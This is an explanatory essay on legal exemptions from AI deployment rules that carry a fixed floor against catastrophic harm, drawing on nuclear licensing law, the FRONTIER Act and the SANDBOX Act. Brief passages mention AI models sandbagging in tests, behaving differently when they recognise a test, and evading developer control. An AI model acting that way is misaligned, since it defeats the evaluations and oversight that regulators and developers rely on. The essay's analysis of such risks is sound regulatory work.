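# Conditional exemptions from AI deployment rules with a fixed floor against catastrophic harm

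## What an exemption with a catastrophic-harm floor is

An exemption from an AI deployment rule is legal permission to release or use an AI system without doing something the rule would otherwise require. Suppose a law requires developers to submit every frontier model for testing before release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. The same law may let some developers skip the tests because an industry would gain from a faster release, an army needs the model, or a university wants it only for research. Exemptions normally carry conditions, and a legislature or an official normally weighs the benefit against the risk before granting one.

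A catastrophic-harm floor is a minimum level of protection against catastrophic harm that every exemption must meet. It is an unusual condition because no benefit, however large, can justify waiving it. Each law sets its own threshold for catastrophic harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A floor on protection is in effect a cap on risk. If the cap is a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe a year, an exemption that adds a larger chance than that does not meet the floor.

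### Why rules have exemptions at all

Rules generalise, so they give the wrong result in some cases. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991) uses the minimum driving age as an example in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. The rule is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, and it uses the age of sixteen as a crude proxy for responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it allows some reckless adults to drive.

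Exemptions help only when a rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases it shouldn't. Few people would object if a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign admitted a well-behaved guide dog, but keeping out bears and pigs takes a broader rule. Likewise, if a pre-release review requirement doesn't cover a dangerous kind of AI system, legislators have to amend the law.

Drafters can't list every exception in advance because they can't foresee them all. Schauer points out that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly can fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when writing it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart went further and held that no one can state the exceptions to legal rules exhaustively. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* sets out a logical framework in which rules can still bind even if Hart is right, but such rules need some procedure for handling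 unforeseen cases. ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, gives much the same practical reasons for allowing exemptions in its recommendations, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), noting that some general laws fit some situations poorly and that emergencies can make compliance impossible.

A second argument for exemptions is that they protect the rule. The usual citation is *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 1969 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. WAIT was a Chicago AM station that had to go off the air at sunset because the Commission reserved its frequency at night for certain stations whose signals reached thinly populated areas with no local radio. WAIT asked for a waiver to broadcast at night, proposing an antenna that would beam its signal away from the areas that the Texas stations on the frequency served. The Commission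 refused, partly because the proposal would break the rules.

The court found this startling, because every application for a waiver shows that the applicant would otherwise break a rule. It sent the case back for proper consideration, without deciding whether WAIT should win. It also held that people are more likely to undercut a rule that makes no allowance for hardship: "The limited safety valve permits a more rigorous adherence to an effective regulation." In the same passage, the court warned agencies not to grant waivers that make the rule ineffective, and said they should grant exceptions under a published standard rather than on a whim.

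This is a judge's reasoning about how institutions behave, and the court did not count rules that had failed because they allowed no exceptions. The reasoning is still plausible, since offices sometimes quietly ignore unworkable policies. But ACUS warns that excusing some parties and not others can be biased or appear so, and that an agency that keeps granting the same waiver should consider rewriting the rule.

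Dissenting in *WAIT Radio*, Judge Danaher pointed out that WAIT's own engineering data showed interference over some 70,700 square miles, home to more than two million people, while Chicago already had over twenty-five AM stations. He thought the failure to meet the interference standard settled the matter. He wanted a limit that could end an application early, which is what a floor is. The majority saw that such a limit can't be the rule the applicant wants relief from, or nobody would ever get a waiver. A drafter therefore has to make the floor a separate standard, less demanding than the rule above it.

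### Four ways out of a rule

The word "exemption" covers several legal devices, and they differ in who decides, and when.

An exclusion from scope is part of a law's definition of what it covers, so nobody applies for it or grants it. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would exclude every developer whose models are all trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

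A waiver is an exemption that a named official or body grants case by case, on application. WAIT Radio asked for one.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test products under temporary waivers while a regulator supervises them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016.

An emergency override lets officials lift requirements for the length of a crisis. ACUS cites the Stafford Act, under which US agencies that run federal assistance programmes may modify or waive administrative conditions in a major disaster that the president has declared, if state or local authorities ask. (Emergency powers can also run the other way. Under the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes it, emergency orders would restrict a frontier model, and would free nobody from anything.)

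Legal texts use "waiver" and "exemption" inconsistently. The Administrative Conference of the United States uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly given an agency the power to excuse someone, and "exemption" when that power is only implied. US nuclear regulations use "exemption" for what is plainly a case-by-case waiver. A clause's effect is therefore a safer guide to its type than its heading.

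The choice of legal device matters for a floor. A waiver involves an application and a reviewer who can check the risk. An exclusion from scope has no such review, so the legislature has to get the boundary right the first time. The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act shows how an exclusion can go wrong. It would require companies to report certain incidents, but not those inside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test.

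### Balancing everything, or clearing the floor first

Once there is an application and somebody to judge it, there are two basic ways to design the decision.

Under pure balancing, the reviewer weighs everything together, including profits, jobs, scientific value, minor harms and the chance of catastrophe. The applicant gets the exemption if the benefits outweigh the risks. Catastrophic risk may count very heavily, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

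Under a floor-first test, the reviewer first considers only whether the exemption would push catastrophic risk past the floor. This step is cost-blind, meaning the reviewer ignores what compliance would cost the applicant and what the public would lose if the exemption were refused. If the exemption fails this step, the reviewer refuses it. If it passes, the reviewer weighs its benefits against its risks, including any catastrophic risk that remains below the floor, and may still refuse it.

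Both designs exist in law, and one US regulation has both in the same section. *Specific exemptions*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on exempting reactor licensees in two paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), an exemption must be lawful, pose no "undue risk" to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. The Commission also won't consider an exemption without special circumstances, such as hardship well beyond what it expected when it wrote the rule, or a need for temporary relief by a licensee that has tried in good faith to comply. Hardship can therefore help an applicant get a request considered, but it cannot justify an exemption that poses an undue risk.

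Paragraph (b) lists factors for the Commission to balance: the environmental impact, whether it could be repaired, whether the work would rule out alternatives, and how delay would harm the applicant, consumers and the public's power supply. No factor takes priority, probably because paragraph (b) covers only work done before a construction permit, when there is no reactor to melt down. If so, the drafters allowed open-ended balancing where the worst outcome was a damaged site, but set a condition that had to be met first for exemptions that affected reactor safety. That partly supports the floor-first design in AI law, though only by analogy, since nuclear engineers have decades of experience with what makes a reactor fail.

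Under *Specific exemptions*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for the people who operate reactors, an exemption must be lawful, must "not endanger life or property", and must otherwise be in the public interest.

The weak point in paragraph (a) is the word "undue", because it leaves the standard of comparison open. If a reviewer decides what is undue by comparing it with the benefits, the benefits enter the step that was supposed to exclude them, and the floor-first test becomes pure balancing. A numerical floor is harder to manipulate this way, although somebody still has to estimate the risk, and that estimate can be manipulated too.

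In Schauer's terms, a decision-maker can treat a rule as transparent, setting it aside whenever its purpose points elsewhere, or as entrenched, following it even when it gives the wrong answer. Pure balancing treats every rule as transparent, while the floor-first test entrenches only the floor and leaves the rest open. Schauer also describes a middle position, rule-sensitive particularism, in which the official makes the best decision overall but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A reviewer who says "I gave the floor great weight, but this model will cure diseases" is taking this position. That sounds like respect for the floor, but in practice it is still pure balancing, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the floor.

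The case against a floor is that it will sometimes block an exemption worth granting, and its defenders have to accept this. Pure balancing would never make that mistake if the estimates were perfect.

The case for a fixed floor is that nobody has perfect estimates. The benefits of releasing a product are near and easy to picture, and the applicant has every reason to document them. The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is a judgement, and such judgements tend to shift in a firm's favour when a large sum of money depends on them. Schauer argues that rules are largely devices for allocating power. A floor fits that account because it takes the question of catastrophic risk away from the reviewer, on the theory that someone considering an attractive application is badly placed to answer it. Schauer also describes a dilemma that no drafting can fully remove, because authority looks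 different to those who impose a rule than to those who live under it. A legislature can have good reason to forbid officials from ever trading catastrophic risk against benefits, even though an official facing an exceptional case has what looks like good reason to do so.

The safety-valve argument also applies to the floor. If a rule without exemptions invites people to undercut it, a floor without exemptions should too. The best reply is that applicants can still seek exemptions from the rule itself for hardship, poor fit or public benefit, and the floor bars only exemptions that would add a lot of catastrophic risk. The legal reasoning in *WAIT Radio* is less of a threat, because the court relied on the Commission's duty to serve the public interest in individual cases. When a legislature writes a floor into statute, it limits the agency's power, and an agency can't waive a requirement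 without legal authority. But the legislature can still repeal the floor, and the applicants with the most to gain will ask it to.

### The "federal floor" is something else

In American AI policy, "floor" also has a different meaning, which comes from the debate over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling is a standard that they may not. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would have displaced state limits on AI development for three years. The head of an advocacy group told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft created a "federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed what Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President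 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would stand and weaker ones would be displaced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes at the start of December.

A catastrophic-harm floor limits what any government's exemptions may permit, whereas a federal floor determines which government may set stricter rules. A law can have either one without the other. Congress could set a federal floor whose exemptions ignore catastrophic risk, or it could cap how strict state rules may be and still refuse every exemption above a fixed level of danger. From here on, "floor" alone means the limit on exemptions.

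### An invented case

The case below is invented, and so is every number in it. A law requires a 60-day government review before a developer may release a new AI model. One developer applies for a waiver so that it can release its model without the review. The figures are these:

- The benefits of the exemption come to $2 billion a year, half of it the developer's own profit.
- The exemption adds a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a catastrophe.
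- The catastrophe, if it happened, would cost $100 billion.
- The law's floor is a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for each exemption.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is a marginal risk, meaning the risk that the exemption adds. It excludes the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe even after going through the review. The floor applies to each exemption separately. Limiting the total risk from all exemptions would require a separate clause, called an aggregate cap.

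To use pure balancing, a reviewer needs to know the benefits, the added chance of catastrophe and the cost of a catastrophe, and must decide whether the developer's profit should count as a public benefit. The floor-first test requires the reviewer to compare the added chance with the floor before considering the $2 billion.

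## Setting the floor

The floor in the invented case was easy to apply because the law and the applicant both supplied numbers. Real thresholds for AI are mostly stated in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes current thresholds as largely qualitative or based on what a model can do. A drafter can state a floor as a size of harm, a probability, a capability or a banned act. The choice determines what evidence a reviewer will need and how an applicant might evade the floor.

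### Four forms of floor

Legislatures usually start by defining the floor by the size of the harm. This is the easiest kind of floor to apply after a disaster, because coroners can count the dead and insurers can value the damage. But a reviewer has to decide on an exemption before any harm occurs, so they must estimate how likely the model is to cause harm on that scale. The size alone doesn't determine what likelihood is too high. Applicants can also dispute what counts toward the total, such as whether two attacks are one incident, whether a victim would have died anyway, or whether lost business is damage.

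Adding a probability fills the gap. The clause might read, "No exemption may add more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people." Applying it requires a risk model, which estimates how often each route to the disaster would begin, how often it would succeed and how much harm it would do. The developer will probably build the risk model, since it usually knows most about the AI system, but someone independent has to check it, because a developer that wants a low figure can leave scenarios out or pick a convenient baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on marginal risk but measure it from inconsistent starting points. An applicant that compares its system with an equally dangerous rival will find that its own adds almost no risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI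 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

Most AI companies name a capability that a model must not have without safeguards, instead of using probabilities. A policy might forbid the release of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, unless filters block such requests and the company has secured the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. One advantage of this approach is that developers, outside laboratories and government institutes can all test for a capability before release. But a capability is only a proxy for risk, because the same model is more dangerous where attackers are numerous and defences are poor. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a phrase like "meaningful uplift"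 identifies the right concern about biological weapons but is too vague to enforce consistently. A developer can also pass by testing half-heartedly or by counting a weak filter as a safeguard. The model itself may underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging.

A ban on an act requires the least measurement. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines work this way, and the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. For exemptions, a clause could forbid any waiver that lets a developer publish a model's weights without first testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. An inspector can check compliance without estimating a probability. But the ban covers only what the drafter thought of, and a developer can often do something similar instead. For example, if the law bans publishing weights, a company can sell unfiltered online access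 to the same model.

A good floor probably combines several of these forms. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Touzet and others that recommends absolute guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and probabilistic assessment of the rest. For exemptions, this would mean a short list of acts that no waiver may permit, plus a probability limit that reviewers apply through capability tests.

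### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

American legislators have mostly worked on the size of harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, has a detailed definition of catastrophic risk. It was still a bill at the start of December. A risk is catastrophic under the definition only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
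- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does something on a list. It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; or it commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

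The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up. Suppose a model helps a hundred gangs attack a hundred hospitals in one year, and ten patients die in each attack. A thousand people die, but if each attack is a separate incident, none comes near 50. A reviewer could reasonably treat all the attacks as one incident, since one release made them possible. The applicant could just as reasonably disagree, because the bill doesn't define "incident". The two thresholds also don't combine. An attack that killed 45 people, injured nobody else and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

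Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the June discussion draft, then called the Great American AI Act, with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting signature. The definitions of catastrophic risk largely matched, but the state laws required the harm to come from a single incident and the federal draft did not. By July the sponsors had added this requirement, which narrowed the federal definition and brought it closer to the states'. Jackson and colleagues give the same figures for SB 53. This agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because the federal drafters were working from the state laws.

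The "foreseeable and material" definition may cover fewer risks for a developer that doesn't look for them, because it will foresee fewer. This matters in practice because most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A drafter could instead count a risk as foreseeable if a competent search would have found it.

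"Material" has no number attached, and the bill's list of definitions doesn't explain it. If an attack that would kill a million people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected toll is 100 deaths. One reviewer might call that risk plainly material, while another might dismiss it because the attack almost certainly won't happen. Reviewers would therefore still have to make the judgement that a floor is supposed to take away from them.

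The list of routes to harm also has gaps. If a model running a chemical plant with no human oversight misread a sensor and released a gas that killed 200 people, the deaths would arguably fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded somebody's control. Murder and assault usually require intent or something near it, and negligent killing isn't on the list. The bill also excludes falls in the value of equity from "property", so a cyberattack that wiped $500 billion off share prices would count only for whatever else it damaged.

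Its treatment of public information is more careful, but inconsistent. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Without this exception, a dangerous model already in use would exempt later models that provide the same information. But the weapons route, which covers only help that is "not publicly available", lacks this exception. A developer could argue that a rival's free model already offers the same help, so its own model adds no catastrophic risk.

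The definition is also limited because it applies only to frontier models, and the bill would let the official in charge raise the computing threshold for those models but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a dangerous model could appear below the threshold.

Finally, the U.S. House of Representatives bill specifies a size of harm but no maximum probability. Developers would identify their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write. The bill defines catastrophe but does not yet set a floor, because its test of acceptable mitigation allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the risk.

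### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

To set a floor, a legislature has to state what probability of a given harm is tolerable, and a reviewer has to estimate the actual probability. Companies have done little to state what probability they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues checked whether 12 companies had stated a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, as a probability and a severity. All 12 scored below 25% on this, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers, who all worked at the non-profit SaferAI, used criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice. The scores are from 2025, and companies often revise these policies.

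For the second task, Jackson and colleagues reviewed the available methods and held a workshop with 22 experts. One method, by Murray and others, starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company's network. The modellers estimate from past data how often such attacks happen without AI, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then look at a model's test scores and judge how far its help would raise each figure. A computer draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible annual damage. A second method estimates whether a threat passes a set limit by using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it.

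Both methods are useful because they make assumptions explicit. A reviewer can see that an applicant expects 200 attackers a year and ask why the figure isn't 2,000. But a floor has to be set as an absolute figure, and the absolute figures these methods produce are open to serious doubt.

Correlation between the steps of an attack can greatly change the risk estimate. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000, which is the floor in the invented case. If success at the first step guarantees success at the rest, the chance is 1 in 10. Modelling the correlations properly is laborious, since five variables have ten pairs that might be correlated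 and ten variables have forty-five.

An estimate that adds up modelled scenarios tends to be a lower bound, because it omits the scenarios nobody has modelled. The workshop participants recognised this and thought such estimates were better suited to tasks like comparing safeguards than to setting thresholds. Setting a floor requires an estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

The hardest problem is that nobody can check estimates of catastrophic risk against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in question haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The estimates therefore rely on expert judgement, and few people know both AI and, say, virology. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which is cheaper but means using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems.

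Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models can still be useful, because a model has to help people decide under uncertainty, which is a lower standard than predicting the future, and because several imperfect models can be compared to see where they agree. This is a fair defence of risk modelling in general but a weaker one of a numerical floor. Two models can agree that one safeguard is better than another and still produce risk estimates that differ a hundredfold, which could change whether an application passes. A drafter can still write a number into the law to show how much safety the legislature wants, but the law shouldn't let an applicant pass on the basis of one calculated estimate.

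### How many tests it would take

If a developer runs the system many times and nothing goes wrong, that is evidence that the failure rate is low. But the rate has to be so low that testing may not be able to confirm it, so testing may not get around these arguments.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

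(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials.

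A developer can automate 300,000 trials of a chatbot, but those trials test the failure rate per attempt, and the floor is a rate per year. Suppose a million people a year try to get dangerous help from the system, and any one success would cause a catastrophe. To keep the yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, the failure rate per attempt has to be below 1 in 100 billion, and the developer would need about 300 billion clean trials to show that. If only one success in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the developer would still need 300 million.

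The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred thousand variations on one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300,000. Real attackers look for methods that work and share them, rather than choosing their attempts at random. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in the test than in real use.

Testing is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, a developer would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any failure in 1,000 trials. So if a failure turns up, the true rate is almost certainly higher than 1 in 100,000. A reviewer can therefore refuse an application after a small number of tests, but cannot approve one on tests alone.

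### Deciding without the number

Regulators who can't measure a small probability directly can still make a decision in which errors tend to fall on the safe side.

One method is to set a capability limit below the point where the danger is thought to begin. Suppose biologists think that a model becomes useful to a bioterrorist when it answers about 60% of the questions on a laboratory test. The regulator might require safeguards at 40%. The margin allows for bad tests and for users who get more out of a model than the testers did. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They also recommend pairing each limit with a measure of how well the safeguards work. In this example, if a model scores above 40%, filters must stop a stated share of attempts by skilled testers, and the company must pause development or deployment if it can't reach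 that share.

Margins work for probabilities too. If reviewers think an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, they can require a best guess of 1 in 10 million before treating a floor of 1 in 100,000 as met. Margins also lead reviewers to refuse some harmless applications. In the capability example, every model that scores between 40% and 60% must have safeguards that it might not need.

The other method is to put the burden of proof on the applicant, so the reviewer refuses an exemption when the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Because the applicant controls most of the evidence, it would gain by testing less if the regulator had to prove danger instead.

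Applied literally, though, a burden of proof would end all exemptions, since nobody can prove that a risk is as low as 1 in 100,000. The law has to state what evidence is enough. A common candidate is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that safety cases usually make: the model can't do the dangerous thing, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first is the easiest to check, but it fails once a model has the capability. Jackson and colleagues caution that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or produce a probability. Accepting one is still a judgement, but the applicant has had to set out reasoning that others can challenge.

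### Nuclear power's cost-blind floor

The fullest working example of a floor is American nuclear licensing, which has used an unquantified standard for decades. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 the NRC issued a rule on backfitting, its term for ordering changes at a plant that already has a licence. The rule allowed a backfit only if the safety gain was substantial and justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never allows the NRC to consider cost when deciding on backfits.

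In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. It read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every licensee, without considering cost in either step. Beyond that level, the NRC may demand further improvements and weigh their costs as strictly as it likes. The court explained that the second tier exists because adequate protection "is not absolute protection".

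The 1985 rule excused the NRC from the cost test when a change was necessary to prevent undue risk. But in the accompanying explanation, the NRC indicated that the cost test would apply whenever it adopted a new or modified view of what counted as undue. Cost could therefore influence where the NRC set the floor, even though it couldn't stop the NRC from enforcing it. The court held that the Act forbids considering cost for either purpose.

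The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The text in force in July 2026, as given in eCFR's *Backfitting*, lifts the cost test both for changes that adequate protection requires and for "defining or redefining" what is adequate. If the NRC finds that a change is necessary for adequate protection, it must order the change. It may consider cost when choosing among several methods, as long as the one it prescribes achieves the objective. A drafter of AI law could copy this division closely by excluding cost from setting and enforcing the floor but allowing it in the choice between safeguards that both meet the floor.

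The decision also helps clarify the word "undue" in the NRC's exemption rule, which seemed to allow weighing risk against cost. The D.C. Circuit observed that the NRC uses "undue risk" and "adequate protection" interchangeably. If the terms are also interchangeable in the exemption rule, an applicant's costs can't help decide what is undue. The rule does allow a safety benefit to make up for a loss of safety, which the eCFR lists among the special circumstances that get a request considered. The applicant must still show that the result is not an undue risk.

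The Act doesn't set a numerical level of protection. Officials can still change the level for reasons other than cost, because the court accepted that the word "adequate" implies some discretion. A floor set without regard to cost is therefore not fixed, though it is harder to change than an ordinary standard.

### What has changed since 2025

The NRC is now rewriting many of the rules around this standard. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which the NRC (2026) says requires a review and wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks" and let applicants propose alternatives to fixed limits, such as those on temperature and pressure, without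 seeking an exemption. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient".

The exemption rule does not apply to an applicant who no longer needs an exemption. Under the proposal, the alternatives would still have to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection, so the floor would apply through the ordinary licence review instead. Nieh expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

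A separate proposal from the NRC (2026) would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. ALARA requires licensees to keep doses below those limits where they reasonably can, so the change would mostly remove protection above the floor. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed February 17, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

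Other changes concern how the NRC checks compliance. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that critics feared lower standards, and that the NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that applicants must meet every existing requirement. According to the same article, commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff. In November the NRC set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, with the most complex usually on an 18-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

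Later that month, the NRC moved to limit its independent safety committee to the reviews the agency believes the statute requires. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant adverse comments arrive by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

Only Congress can change the words "adequate protection", and these rules leave them as they are. But the rules may affect how reliably the NRC finds out that a plant falls short, because the people who apply this floor could have less time, less help and less experience. It is too early to tell whether this will happen.

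### Why AI has no equivalent record

A drafter who models AI rules on nuclear licensing won't have comparable evidence about risk. Nuclear engineers have also seen few severe accidents, and their advantage comes mainly from being able to break an accident into smaller failures. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, traced how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators might fail together and assigned a probability to each failure. Because plants have many similar components, engineers can observe these smaller failures and use them to calculate the probability of a severe accident. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained in its lawsuit that the 1985 rule encouraged too much reliance on such calculations.

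Nobody can look up how often a language model will fail to refuse to help with a weapon, the way an engineer can look up how often a valve fails. The model works in open-ended settings, its errors can look like correct answers, and its developer may replace it before anyone has collected a useful record. Much of the danger also depends on attackers, who adapt to safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Wisakanto and others adapted from the nuclear industry to work within these limits. Assessors trace routes from a system's abilities to possible harms, sort the risks into broad bands and write down their assumptions, instead of calculating a single probability from past failures.

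Better incident records would help researchers estimate marginal risk. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether an AI system helped to find or exploit a flaw, even when other sources confirm that one did. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it, which is the baseline they need for the estimate.

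## Granting exemptions for economic and research reasons

The drafter of a law with a floor still has to decide which reasons can justify an exemption and how an applicant gets one. A firm that wants to sell a product sooner usually has to apply for a waiver, which an official reviews. Research is more often excluded from the law's scope, so a laboratory decides for itself that the rule doesn't apply. The most detailed American proposal for economic waivers has a long procedure but no floor. Europe's research exclusions are based on the assumption that a model can do little harm before its release. Tests at two AI companies cast doubt on that assumption in July 2026.

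### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would create a federal regulatory sandbox for AI under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), companies could ask for temporary relief from almost any federal regulation or guidance document, including regulations that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. Kraus (2026) notes in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the programme could not waive federal statutes, rescind state laws or take away consumers' rights to sue.

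The complete bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), from a database of AI legislation, sets out these steps:

1. The applicant names each rule it wants lifted, describes the benefits and the foreseeable risks, and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks once it has taken precautions. Any company under federal jurisdiction may apply if it has a US business or plans to set one up soon.
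2. The director sends the application within 14 days to every agency that enforces one of those rules.
3. Each agency consults industry and technical experts, weighs the benefits against the risks, and decides within 90 days. It may request one 30-day extension.
4. If an agency misses the deadline, the director must presume that it doesn't object and may proceed.
5. If an agency refuses, the applicant may appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide and can grant the waiver despite the refusal.
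6. The applicant signs an agreement with the director and the agency on how it will reduce the risks. The waiver then lasts two years, with up to four renewals of two years each, so it can run for ten years.

In step 3, the agency decides purely by weighing benefits against risks. No clause in the bill sets a level of risk at which the agency or the director must refuse an exemption.

Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency considers whether the plan would help consumers, create jobs, expand economic opportunities, further AI development or make the applicant's own business more efficient. In the invented case, the reviewer had to decide whether the developer's profit should count as a public benefit. The Act comes close to settling that question in the developer's favour.

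The list of risks is narrower and may not include catastrophic risk. Agencies weigh the benefits against health and safety risks and the risks of economic damage and of unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. A 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a catastrophe isn't likely in any ordinary sense, so an applicant could reasonably argue that the agency must leave it out. The agency could reply that the definition covers any hazard that would probably kill people if it occurred. Economic damage means physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so a cyberattack that shut a stock exchange for a week probably wouldn't count.

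The director would have to take public comment and then publish criteria for assessing these risks, and could include a floor in them. But a later director could remove it, and the programme's stated purpose is to encourage AI development and the jobs that come with it.

### Silence, appeals and renewals

Under a "deemed approval" rule, an application counts as approved if the reviewer misses a deadline. The SANDBOX Act comes close to this. If the agency that knows the subject doesn't respond in time, the waiver isn't granted automatically, but the director can go ahead without the agency's assessment.

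Automatically approving an application when the deadline passes is a bad default for catastrophic risk. An agency is most likely to run out of time on applications with ambiguous evidence, which a reviewer applying a floor should refuse. The deadline does protect applicants from an agency that delays a decision for years, but a law can address that problem in other ways, which the drafters of the floor have to take into account.

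An agency that does answer in time will find it easier to approve than to refuse. To approve, it lists the foreseeable risks and describes how the applicant will reduce them and how consumers will be protected. To refuse, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, state how likely the harm is, and show why it could not approve part of the application or have the applicant change it. An honest agency would struggle to state how likely an AI catastrophe is, because nobody can estimate that well. The applicant must first make a case for the waiver, but the bill then puts much of the burden of proof on the agency.

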